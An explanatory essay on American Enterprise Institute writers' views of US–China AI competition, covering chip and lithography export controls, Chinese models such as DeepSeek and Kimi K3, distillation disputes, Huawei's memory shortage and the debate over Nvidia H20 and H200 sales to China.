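# The American Enterprise Institute on US–China AI Competition and Chip Export Controls

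## What are the chip export controls, and who at AEI writes about them?

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is a centre-right think tank in Washington whose scholars write on economics, foreign policy and technology. Several of them write about artificial intelligence (AI) as an area of rivalry between the United States and China, and much of this work concerns export controls, which forbid a sale abroad or require a government licence for it. The controls they discuss cover both AI chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, and the machinery for making those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls.

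The current controls date from October 2022. An essay in Brookings' *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World* (2024) explains that, unlike with most sanctions, Washington wanted only to slow the growth of China's technical abilities and did not expect to change its behaviour. The controls' success therefore depends on what Chinese firms can make and buy, and how much sooner they could have done so without them.

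### Why chips became a tool of policy

In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026) explains that AI developers need processors for training and inference. Training builds a model by running vast datasets through it. Inference is running the finished model to answer users, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Compute is the total processing power available for both.

A developer can get more compute from better chips or from more of them. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, expresses the assumption behind the controls as a formula in which performance equals quality times quantity. By that formula, 10,000 chips that each do half the work of the best model equal 5,000 of the best, but in practice the connections between chips and the speed at which memory supplies them with data limit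 the total. For much of the history of the controls, officials have been discovering that they had left out one of these factors.

Chips suit export controls because very few companies can make them, and nearly all of those companies are in the United States or allied countries. The American firms Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI chips. Chip designers depend on software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) leads in fabrication, which turns designs into silicon. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. According to CSIS, the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung held 53 and 38 per cent of the HBM market in 2023, and the American firm Micron held 9 per cent. Packaging then joins processors and memory into one module.

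Lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light, is even more concentrated. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres describe the market in an American Enterprise Institute report, *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which cost $150–400 million each and use 13.5-nanometre light. ASML also ships 90 per cent of deep ultraviolet immersion (DUVi) machines, the older kind, which use 193-nanometre light and a layer of water between lens and wafer. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that restricting lithography is the best way to limit China's supply of compute, though they also count memory and packaging as bottlenecks.

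### Licences, lists and foreign goods

A company that wants to sell a controlled product to China applies to BIS for a licence. For the most sensitive goods, BIS has a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. BIS clarified in 2023 that the presumption still allows case-by-case approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

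Some controls apply to products and others to customers. The Entity List names foreign companies and people whose activities BIS considers contrary to US security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to supply them. A listing can restrict goods that no technical threshold covers. The list's weakness is that it covers only the companies and subsidiaries it names. In November 2020 the Chinese technology company Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers.

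Under the foreign direct product rule, if a factory in Taiwan or the Netherlands uses American technology, software or equipment to make an item, BIS can require a licence for it even if the item never enters the United States. BIS applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, covering any firm that used American tools to make Huawei's chips. Because American tools are so common in chipmaking, the rule applies very widely, and allied governments have reason to dislike it.

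### The rules from October 2022 to January 2025

Nvidia and AMD were the first to learn of the new US chip export controls. Restrictions on their sales of high-end chips to China became public on 1 September 2022, and the full policy followed on 7 October, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Washington had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of China, an approach National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan called a "sliding scale". Sullivan now wanted as large a lead as possible. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* describes the October measures as the most expansive export control action in decades.

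The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), covered both chips and the means of making them. Sellers needed licences for advanced AI chips, for goods going into Chinese supercomputers, and for equipment going to plants in China that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, or storage memory with 128 layers or more. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would decide those for foreign-owned plants case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help such plants develop or produce chips, and sellers needed one to supply parts to Chinese firms trying to build their own chipmaking tools.

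The chip rule covered chips that combined high processing power with a fast connection to other chips, at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia quickly and legally got around it by cutting the connection speed of its A100 and H100 chips to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. BIS later judged that these chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*.

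In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. According to CSIS, it also cut the threshold for processing power from 4,800 to 1,600 on the bureau's scale, because buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. BIS added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's processing power divided by its area. A chip that scores 2,000 on 400 square millimetres has the same density as one that scores 4,000 on 800, so designers could no longer avoid the controls by making a smaller but equally efficient chip. The new rules covered the A800 and H800. To stop Chinese firms buying through third countries, BIS extended licence requirements to more than 40 other countries and to certain purchases anywhere in the world for companies headquartered in China.

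Equipment was harder to control because the most important supplier was Dutch. The United States had acted without the support of any other country, which War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023) called a risky gamble. Foreign toolmakers could fill the orders that American ones had to turn down. That June, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), another think tank, also concluded that Washington needed Japan and the Netherlands for the controls to work.

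The Dutch government had barred EUV exports to China since 2019. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed informally to restrict other lithography tools as well, and Japan went on to control a broad range of chipmaking equipment. CSIS says the Dutch decided in March 2023 to restrict the most advanced DUVi machines, while Fedasiuk and Torres write that the Netherlands did not extend its controls to advanced DUVi and inspection tools until September 2024. Both accounts can be correct if the 2023 decision covered only ASML's newest immersion models. Fedasiuk and Torres say the delay gave Chinese chipmakers two years to stock up. China now uses DUVi machines to print advanced chips by exposing each layer several times.

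The earlier controls also omitted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A fast processor sits idle when data reach it too slowly, and HBM delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, compared with about 25 gigabytes for ordinary memory. Huawei's best AI chips still depended on HBM from Samsung. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), released on 2 December, extended the controls to HBM, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 names to the Entity List.

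The December package also dealt with factories abroad. An American toolmaker could not ship a machine from the United States to an advanced Chinese plant, but its overseas factory could sell the plant the same machine if no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. BIS responded with two new foreign direct product rules, one for specified tools bound for China and one for tools bound for certain listed companies. Both cover equipment that contains even one American chip. BIS exempted countries with similar controls.

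The controls were hard to enforce at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, because they covered its advanced plant but not an older-generation plant, and an automated overhead track carried wafers between the two. BIS now told exporters to treat such a physical link as a warning sign.

Chinese companies could still use chips in other countries' data centres over the internet, without importing them, so the last rule of the period, the AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025, was meant to cover the whole world. It sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners needed no licences, most other countries could get chips up to a cap on total computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced closed American models. The second Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025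 and has since moved to let Nvidia sell its H20 and H200 chips in China.

### The AEI writers

AEI states in its publications that it "does not take institutional positions on any issues" and that the views are the authors' own. A proposal in an AEI paper therefore represents only the views of the people who wrote it.

Derek Scissors is the economist of the group. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Derek Scissors* (2024), a biography for congressional testimony, lists him as a senior fellow who studies the Chinese and Indian economies and American economic relations with Asia. He is also chief economist of the China Beige Book, which supplies data on China's economy. Zack Cooper, another senior fellow, has a security background. He studies US strategy in Asia and has worked at the White House and the Pentagon, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Zack Cooper*.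 Fedasiuk, a fellow, works on US–China relations and technology and teaches at Georgetown University. James Pethokoukis writes about economic growth and technology, and focuses more on what AI could do for the American economy.

### Scissors on technology controls before 2025

Scissors called for tighter controls seven months before the October 2022 rules, in an interview with Garrett O'Brien (2022), *Derek Scissors on the Case for Partial Decoupling*. Congress had told the Commerce Department to control both "emerging" technologies, whose importance was still uncertain, and "foundational" ones, whose importance was already clear. Scissors said Commerce had taken several dozen actions on emerging technologies and none on foundational ones. The department said American firms would lose business unless allies joined in. Scissors thought this was backwards, since allies would never act until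 Washington did. He pointed to foreign investment screening, where European governments had copied an American reform once they saw that it could work.

Later events partly proved him right. The United States acted alone, and Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow within a few months. But because the United States went first, China could buy from those allies while they decided.

Scissors's harsher charge was that Commerce saw its main job as protecting exporters' sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) later made much the same complaint, saying that licensing officials could not act as "the voice of business". Some figures support them. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, and the Congressional Research Service cites reports that BIS licensed over $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November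 2020 and April 2021. These figures show how much Commerce allowed, but not its motives. BIS may have thought some of the goods harmless; its guidance on Huawei, for instance, restricted 5G technology but not 4G.

He did not want a complete break with China. He accepted American investment in Chinese consumer goods and elder care, and he did not regard low-end chips as critical. He doubted that the Chinese state could direct enough innovation to drive an economy of that size, but he thought it could make China competitive in a chosen field, naming machine learning as one example.

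By May 2024 Scissors had turned to American investment in China. In *Funding Your Opponent's Technology Is Not Competing*, Scissors (2024) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, on which he had sat in 2022, that it was self-defeating to ban sales of a technology to China while letting Americans fund its development there. Americans held $910 billion of Chinese and Hong Kong securities in 2022. Nobody knew how much of that supported chips or AI, because the Treasury published no breakdown by sector, and Scissors conceded that the share in high-risk sectors might be low. He wanted Congress to ban investment in a short list of critical sectors or, failing that, in any activity for which the government had denied an export licence in the previous five years. President Biden had already ordered limits on investment in Chinese chips and AI, but Scissors expected the order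 to achieve almost nothing, partly because the Treasury was inclined not to restrict stocks and bonds. The implementing rule came out that November.

In the same testimony, Scissors briefly objected to the Entity List, calling it "not sensible for China". The Chinese state can move assets from a listed company to an unlisted one, as the Honor sale illustrates, and a private Chinese firm cannot refuse to cooperate, so he thought controls should name technologies and sectors instead. He went too far in adding that the buyer's identity is not the foundation of export controls. The first Trump administration had expanded them mostly by listing companies, and BIS added its 140 names just over six months after he spoke. In 2026, Fedasiuk and Torres took a similar view of lists and proposed a presumption of denial on advanced lithography machines for every buyer in China.

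## Are the controls holding China back?

On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released a language model called V3. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning model then on sale. A week after its release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. Investors had noticed that DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, while American firms were spending billions on data centres. If a few million dollars was enough to train such a model, there seemed little point in keeping chips from China.

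### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated its training cost by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and final tuning took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million. That is about eight weeks on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips.

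The sum leaves out most of what a company must spend before it can attempt such a run. DeepSeek said that it excluded earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. The sum also counts the cost of renting chips for eight weeks, which is far less than the cost of buying them, and it excludes salaries and R1's later training. It is plausible for one successful run but not comparable with the total budgets of American labs.

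John Villasenor of Brookings concluded that by keeping the best chips from Chinese engineers, Washington had given them a reason to do more with weaker ones, a conclusion that worried supporters of the controls. V3 offers some support for his view. DeepSeek trained it on the H800, a chip whose connections to other chips Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rules, and its engineers worked around that weakness by having the chips exchange data while they computed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, also thinks scarcity gives Chinese labs a strong incentive to tune their software closely to their chips.

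The reply is that Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023, so V3 was partly a product of the looser rules. DeepSeek also remained short of compute. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek later tried to train a successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Scarcity can make a lab more efficient and still leave it with a worse model than it would have built with more chips.

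In 2022, Scissors named machine learning as a field in which the Chinese state might make the country competitive. China did become competitive, but DeepSeek's success came from a company that grew out of a private hedge fund.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The dispute revived in July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3. A week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", a line quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis then ranked K3 above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, behind only those companies' newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

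Fedasiuk responded within two days with an article titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The conventional wisdom had been that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind. Fedasiuk wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted by Shen (2026) in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*.

The British and American government institutes for evaluating AI soon published less flattering results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network,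 K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the best American models completed 28.5.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire took the joint assessment to mean a gap of about six months in cyber skills, and put China six to eight months behind overall. Other official tests gave fairly similar results. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, the American institute, had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind on its combined measure that April. On cyber tasks alone, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

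Fedasiuk's "weeks" therefore looks too short as a general estimate. K3 did rank high, but a ranking doesn't measure how long a Chinese lab would need to match the leader. The cyber tests are also limited because they cover one skill, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards, and K3's overall cyber score rests on a single set of tasks. Still, the official measurements all show gaps of several months. The gap on cyber tasks has been shrinking, though that may not continue. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months and listed export controls among the pressures on Chinese labs.

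The White House said that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, so the model does not show that China can do without them.

### Distillation

The White House also accused Moonshot of distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another. A lab sends a stronger model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and uses the answers as training data. American labs do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but their terms of service forbid rivals from doing it.

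On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distillation on an industrial scale. Fedasiuk (2026), in *Trump should crack down on Chinese AI distillation*, describes tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and intermediaries used to get around access restrictions. China's commerce ministry called the allegations "groundless" and said distillation is a neutral technique that firms use everywhere.

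Fedasiuk accepts part of that defence. In August, Fedasiuk (2026) had argued in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* against banning distillation, because any customer who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data, and because a ban would protect two or three leading labs and harm every other developer. Fedasiuk objects to the deception and thinks Washington should punish labs that commit large-scale fraud. In October, Fedasiuk named the Entity List and financial sanctions as possible tools.

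In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Lisa Klaassen (2026) objects that Washington is inconsistent because it calls it fair use when American labs train on the world's writing, but a malicious attack when Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models. Fedasiuk's distinction partly answers this objection, since fake accounts are deceptive whatever one thinks of copyright, but it does not explain why a company's terms of service should deserve more protection than an author's copyright.

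The size of the gap depends partly on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Distillation requires a model that someone else has already built, so it can help a lab stay close to the leader but not overtake it. If Chinese labs relied on it heavily, test scores would overstate what they could do alone. There is some evidence that they do. K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude, and McGuire also noted that its language resembles Claude Fable's. The Decoder suggested that K3's weak cyber results fit the distillation allegations. One possible reason is that American companies' safeguards block many dangerous answers, leaving a copier less to learn from.

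Fedasiuk nevertheless thinks Washington overrates distillation. R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, and Moonshot's work on teams of cooperating AI agents was its own. Dean Ball of OpenAI, the company with the most reason to blame copying, said distillation could not explain K3's performance, and Kyle Chan of Brookings agreed, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Fedasiuk concludes that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

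McGuire uses the same point to argue for chip controls. Distillation replaces only part of training, and a lab still needs compute for the rest and for running the finished model. Since the United States probably cannot stop distillation, McGuire would cut off the compute that labs need to benefit from it.

### Will China's best models stay open?

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, which partly offsets the shortage of chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot do not need enough chips to serve the whole world if users can run the models themselves. K3, for example, is too large for an ordinary computer and has to run on advanced chips in data centres, almost all of them American designs. Open weights may reconcile two of Fedasiuk's statements from 2026. In April, Fedasiuk and Torres wrote that Chinese labs lacked the compute to serve their models to the global public, and in August Fedasiuk wrote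 that Chinese open models accounted for most of the world's AI workloads.

In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, published on 1 October, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Observers had been predicting something similar since R1, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out in August that the open releases had kept coming. Xi Jinping had called for open source and openness in July, but in the same speech he asked for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

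Within three weeks of Fedasiuk's forecast, China had proposed export controls of its own on AI. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke judged that Beijing was making clear it could stop the releases, but was not doing so. The forecast has not yet come true, but the proposal makes it more plausible.

If Beijing does close off China's best models, that would suggest it thinks they are worth guarding, since a government has little reason to lock up models that are far behind its rival's. Closure would also make the gap between Chinese and American models harder to measure, because outsiders could no longer download the Chinese ones and test them. The chip controls would matter more too, since a lab that keeps its model closed has to find the chips to run it for every customer.

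### The lithography loophole

*The Lithography Loophole*, an American Enterprise Institute report by Fedasiuk and Torres, is about China's future supply of chips. Chinese chipmakers lack EUV machines, so they rely on multi-patterning, which means exposing each layer repeatedly on DUVi machines. In 2022, SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made this way.

The method is expensive because every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's more advanced 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, and that as few as 20 per cent of its chips work. SMIC and Huawei accept that cost and failure rate, which a commercial manufacturer would not, because the controls leave them no better supplier.

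Fedasiuk and Torres estimate how many chips China could make, starting with ASML's shipments in 2024. ASML delivered 129 immersion machines worldwide. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 per cent of those sales, so they probably received about 90 machines, worth $5–7 billion. Most of these can process 275 to 330 wafers an hour. A machine running nonstop at the lower speed would make 2.4 million wafer passes a year, and 90 machines would make about 216 million.

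A modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and roughly a dozen critical layers need two to four exposures each on a DUVi machine. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that the 90 machines could sustain "several million" wafers. They do not show the final division, but readers can check it. If the DUVi machines printed only the dozen critical layers, each wafer would need 24 to 48 passes, and the machines could process 4.5 to 9 million wafers a year. If they printed every layer, each wafer would need about 90 to 115 passes, and the total would fall to about 2 million.

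These figures are upper limits because the calculation assumes that the machines never stop for repairs, adjustments or lack of wafers, and that they make only 7-nanometre logic chips. Chinese plants also use immersion machines to make older chips and memory. If the machines ran half the time and spent half of that time on advanced logic, the total would fall by three-quarters. But the estimate counts only one year's purchases, and China has several hundred of these machines.

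Even a much lower total would be enough for Huawei, whose target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The dies in its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, measured about 665 square millimetres, so roughly 80 fit on a standard wafer. If only one in five worked, Huawei would need about 100,000 wafers. Fedasiuk and Torres are therefore right that China has the lithography capacity to meet the target. But that capacity exceeds Huawei's needs by so much that the number of machines is probably not what limits the company now.

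### Their three proposals

Fedasiuk and Torres want Congress to have BIS control lithography machines based on what the machines can do. They argue that the controls now depend too much on what kind of chip the buyer claims it will make. BIS could set thresholds for measurable properties, such as the size of the lens opening and how accurately the machine lines up successive exposures. They admit that China might import the components separately and assemble a machine itself, and they would extend the controls to vital parts later.

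Their second proposal, the presumption of denial for every buyer in China, would stop unlisted companies buying what listed ones cannot. The third is to stop ASML and other firms in allied countries servicing capable machines already in China. The machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does it on site. Ending this service would be the harshest of the three proposals, because it would reduce the capacity China already has.

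All of this depends on the Dutch, so Fedasiuk and Torres would try diplomacy first and, if it failed, extend the foreign direct product rule to ASML's machines, whose light sources come from Cymer in California. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, takes a similar approach. It would ban the sale and servicing of key chipmaking tools for China, including DUVi machines, and set a negotiation period before the United States imposed stricter controls alone.

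Fedasiuk and Torres concede that the drawbacks would be considerable. ASML's sales to China came to nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue. The Dutch government would resent losing that business, allies might see the wider American rule as overreach, and China would probably retaliate. They think letting China go on buying would do more harm, but they do not quantify the harm in either case.

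They say less about Chinese-made machines. They describe SMIC testing a machine designed for 28-nanometre chips on 7-nanometre ones, as evidence that export controls miss tools that buyers can adapt. According to the article they cite, however, the machine is China's first home-grown immersion lithography tool. A ban on ASML's sales would not stop SMIC from using it, and would give Chinese toolmakers a guaranteed customer. Controls on components might still slow those toolmakers down.

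### Huawei's shortage of memory

The more immediate limit on Huawei is its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its latest, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch's range, the share reaches only 6 per cent.

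Epoch's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips shows how scarce HBM is. Half the chips use slower memory that China can make in quantity. Another 430,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 on other smuggled supplies. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year, so the HBM control is only now taking full effect. It seemed to have little effect in 2025 because Huawei was using up its reserves. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

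Huawei's shortage of fast memory (HBM) weakens the immediate case for the lithography proposals, because more logic dies are of little use without it. Fedasiuk and Torres rank logic as a bigger bottleneck than memory, and it may become so by 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 and the gap in computing per gigabyte to grow to 9 times. The main obstacle would then be the quality of Huawei's chips, which the existing EUV ban limits more than a cap on the number of DUVi machines would.

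The countrywide presumption of denial could have an effect sooner through memory chips, because their makers also use immersion lithography. Epoch's forecast for 2028 depends on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, raising its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000. If CXMT could not buy or maintain the machines for that expansion, Huawei's shortage would last longer.

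Huawei's output is only part of China's compute, however. Chinese labs still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them, which helps explain how their models can be only months behind while Huawei's chips are three to four years behind.

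## Should American companies sell AI chips to China?

Chinese labs would rather use Nvidia's chips than Huawei's, so Washington has to decide whether Nvidia may sell to them. The Trump administration has changed its mind several times since April 2025. Nvidia and its allies in the administration say sales keep China dependent on American technology. Scissors thinks they misread Xi Jinping's goals.

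### The case for selling

Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. A lab that moves to Huawei has to rewrite and retest much of its code, so switching gets harder the longer it uses Nvidia chips. Without Nvidia chips, Chinese developers would put their effort into making Huawei's software work, and Huawei could then sell the result abroad. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, warned in TechRepublic's *Nvidia CEO* against a policy that made America "lose half of the world's developers". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

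Sales also bring in money. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology-policy think tank, argues that exports take revenue from Chinese chipmakers and pay for research into Nvidia's next generation. Huang told an interviewer in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, according to *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025). On this view, the controls have given Huawei a protected home market that it could not have won itself. Milton Mueller goes further in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, arguing that Washington is building the rival it fears by pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers.

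Huang sometimes makes arguments for sales that are hard to reconcile. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Huang treats the sales as making no difference to China's supply of compute but as deciding whether China stays on CUDA. The two claims can be partly reconciled, because writing and testing software takes far fewer chips than training a large model. But companies write software for the chips they expect to run it on, so a supply too small to matter to Chinese labs probably would not keep their developers on CUDA for long.

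### Scissors's reply

On 16 November 2026, Scissors (2026) wrote in *US-China* that Huang and his allies "utterly fail to grasp" how determined Xi is to reduce China's reliance on other countries, and ignore how far he has already succeeded. The article's subtitle is "You Can't Addict Someone Who Has Their Own Lab", though AEI has also listed it with "Wants" instead of "Has". The difference matters because China plainly wants a chip industry that can supply its own labs but does not have one yet.

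The evidence on Beijing's intent favours Scissors. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls. It launched a third, worth $47 billion, in May 2024, when Nvidia could still legally sell the H20 there. In September 2025 Beijing was discouraging Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips, as Mueller acknowledges. Washington had already agreed to release the H20 when Huang complained that October that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, so American controls can't have been the only cause. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, describes Beijing as deliberately giving up American chips to force the growth of its own.

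The controls may still have made Beijing more determined. Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping has made China’s hard-tech rise core to his policy*, argues that American policy is fuelling Xi's plans. That is plausible, although nobody can know how much the controls added. Even so, the dependence argument holds only if sales would weaken China's drive for self-reliance, which seems unlikely when the government has turned its companies away from Nvidia chips they could legally buy.

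The effect of sales is harder to determine, because Chinese companies and Xi want different things. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after trying Huawei's chips, and Nvidia and AMD have asked for licences to sell millions of chips to Chinese buyers. If Washington allowed the sales, Beijing would have to hold back its own AI companies to protect Huawei, which would significantly weaken their models. Sales might therefore keep private Chinese labs on Nvidia's CUDA software for some years, whatever the government's long-term plan.

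Nvidia's sales in China would take little business from Huawei in the meantime. A memory shortage already limits how many good chips Huawei can make, and it has eager customers for those, so most Nvidia chips sold in China would add to the country's compute. Chinese dependence on American chips would also give Washington only limited power. Chips keep working after delivery, so Washington could only threaten to cut off future supplies, and by Huang's own argument, doing so would speed up Chinese self-reliance.

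Rhodium Group estimated how the choice would affect the American lead in computing power. In one scenario, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent computing power from the big American cloud companies. The United States has five times as much compute as China in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, and three times as much if it grows fast. In the other scenario, Washington stops smuggling, tightens restrictions on remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The American lead in 2027 doubles from six times to twelve, and by 2030 it is seventeen times if Chinese production grows slowly and five times if it grows fast.

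Suppose Huang is right that tight controls speed up Chinese production and a softer policy slows it down. The United States would still have five times China's compute in 2030 under either policy, and its lead in 2027 would be larger under tight controls. On Huang's theory, the only drawbacks of tight controls would be Nvidia's lost revenue and a stronger Chinese industry that could keep growing after 2030. Forecasts of Chinese production four years ahead are very uncertain, but the comparison shows that tight controls could be the better policy even if they speed up Huawei's production.

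### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the October 2023 export limits. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025, then reversed that decision within three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump on 10 July, and four days later the company announced that it would resume applying for licences, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. In return, the government asked for 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales to China.

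Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War* and whose commentary and interviews AEI publishes, discussed the H20 that August in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. When the host asked how much of China's rise the United States should accept, Miller wanted to set aside whether China became richer and consider only its technological capabilities. Someone who makes this distinction can oppose a chip sale without opposing trade in general, much as Scissors accepts American investment in Chinese elder care.

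In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 to what he called "approved customers", with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. The H200 came out in 2024 and is one generation behind Blackwell, Nvidia's best. Trump had also considered allowing sales of a Blackwell chip, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips*.

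Miller (2025), in *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China*, wrote that at the start of the year the new administration could have decided either way on chip sales, since its staff included many long-standing China hawks. Miller thought the sale put both national security and the American AI industry at risk. The risk to the industry is less obvious, because Nvidia is part of it. One explanation is a concern among analysts, reported in CSIS's *Export Controls*, that Nvidia would make H200s for China with factory capacity it could have used for American customers.

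That concern bears directly on ITIF's claim about research money. A Chinese order brings in extra revenue if Nvidia can make more chips to fill it, but if the factories are full, it mostly replaces an American order, so the United States loses compute and Nvidia gains little. ITIF supported the H200 decision but opposed the 25 per cent charge, because it undermines the purpose of the sales. The charge also has the drawback of giving the government a share of the proceeds from sales that BIS is supposed to judge on security grounds, which will not reassure anyone who shares Scissors's old suspicion that Commerce puts exporters first.

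BIS issued the detailed rule on 13 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applicants who met extra security conditions, and capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. CNAS estimated that Nvidia might have sold around 2 million H200s to American customers, which would put the cap at about 1 million. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observed that Washington was reopening H200 sales while Congress was becoming more interested in restricting remote access, which sent mixed signals about the controls' purpose.

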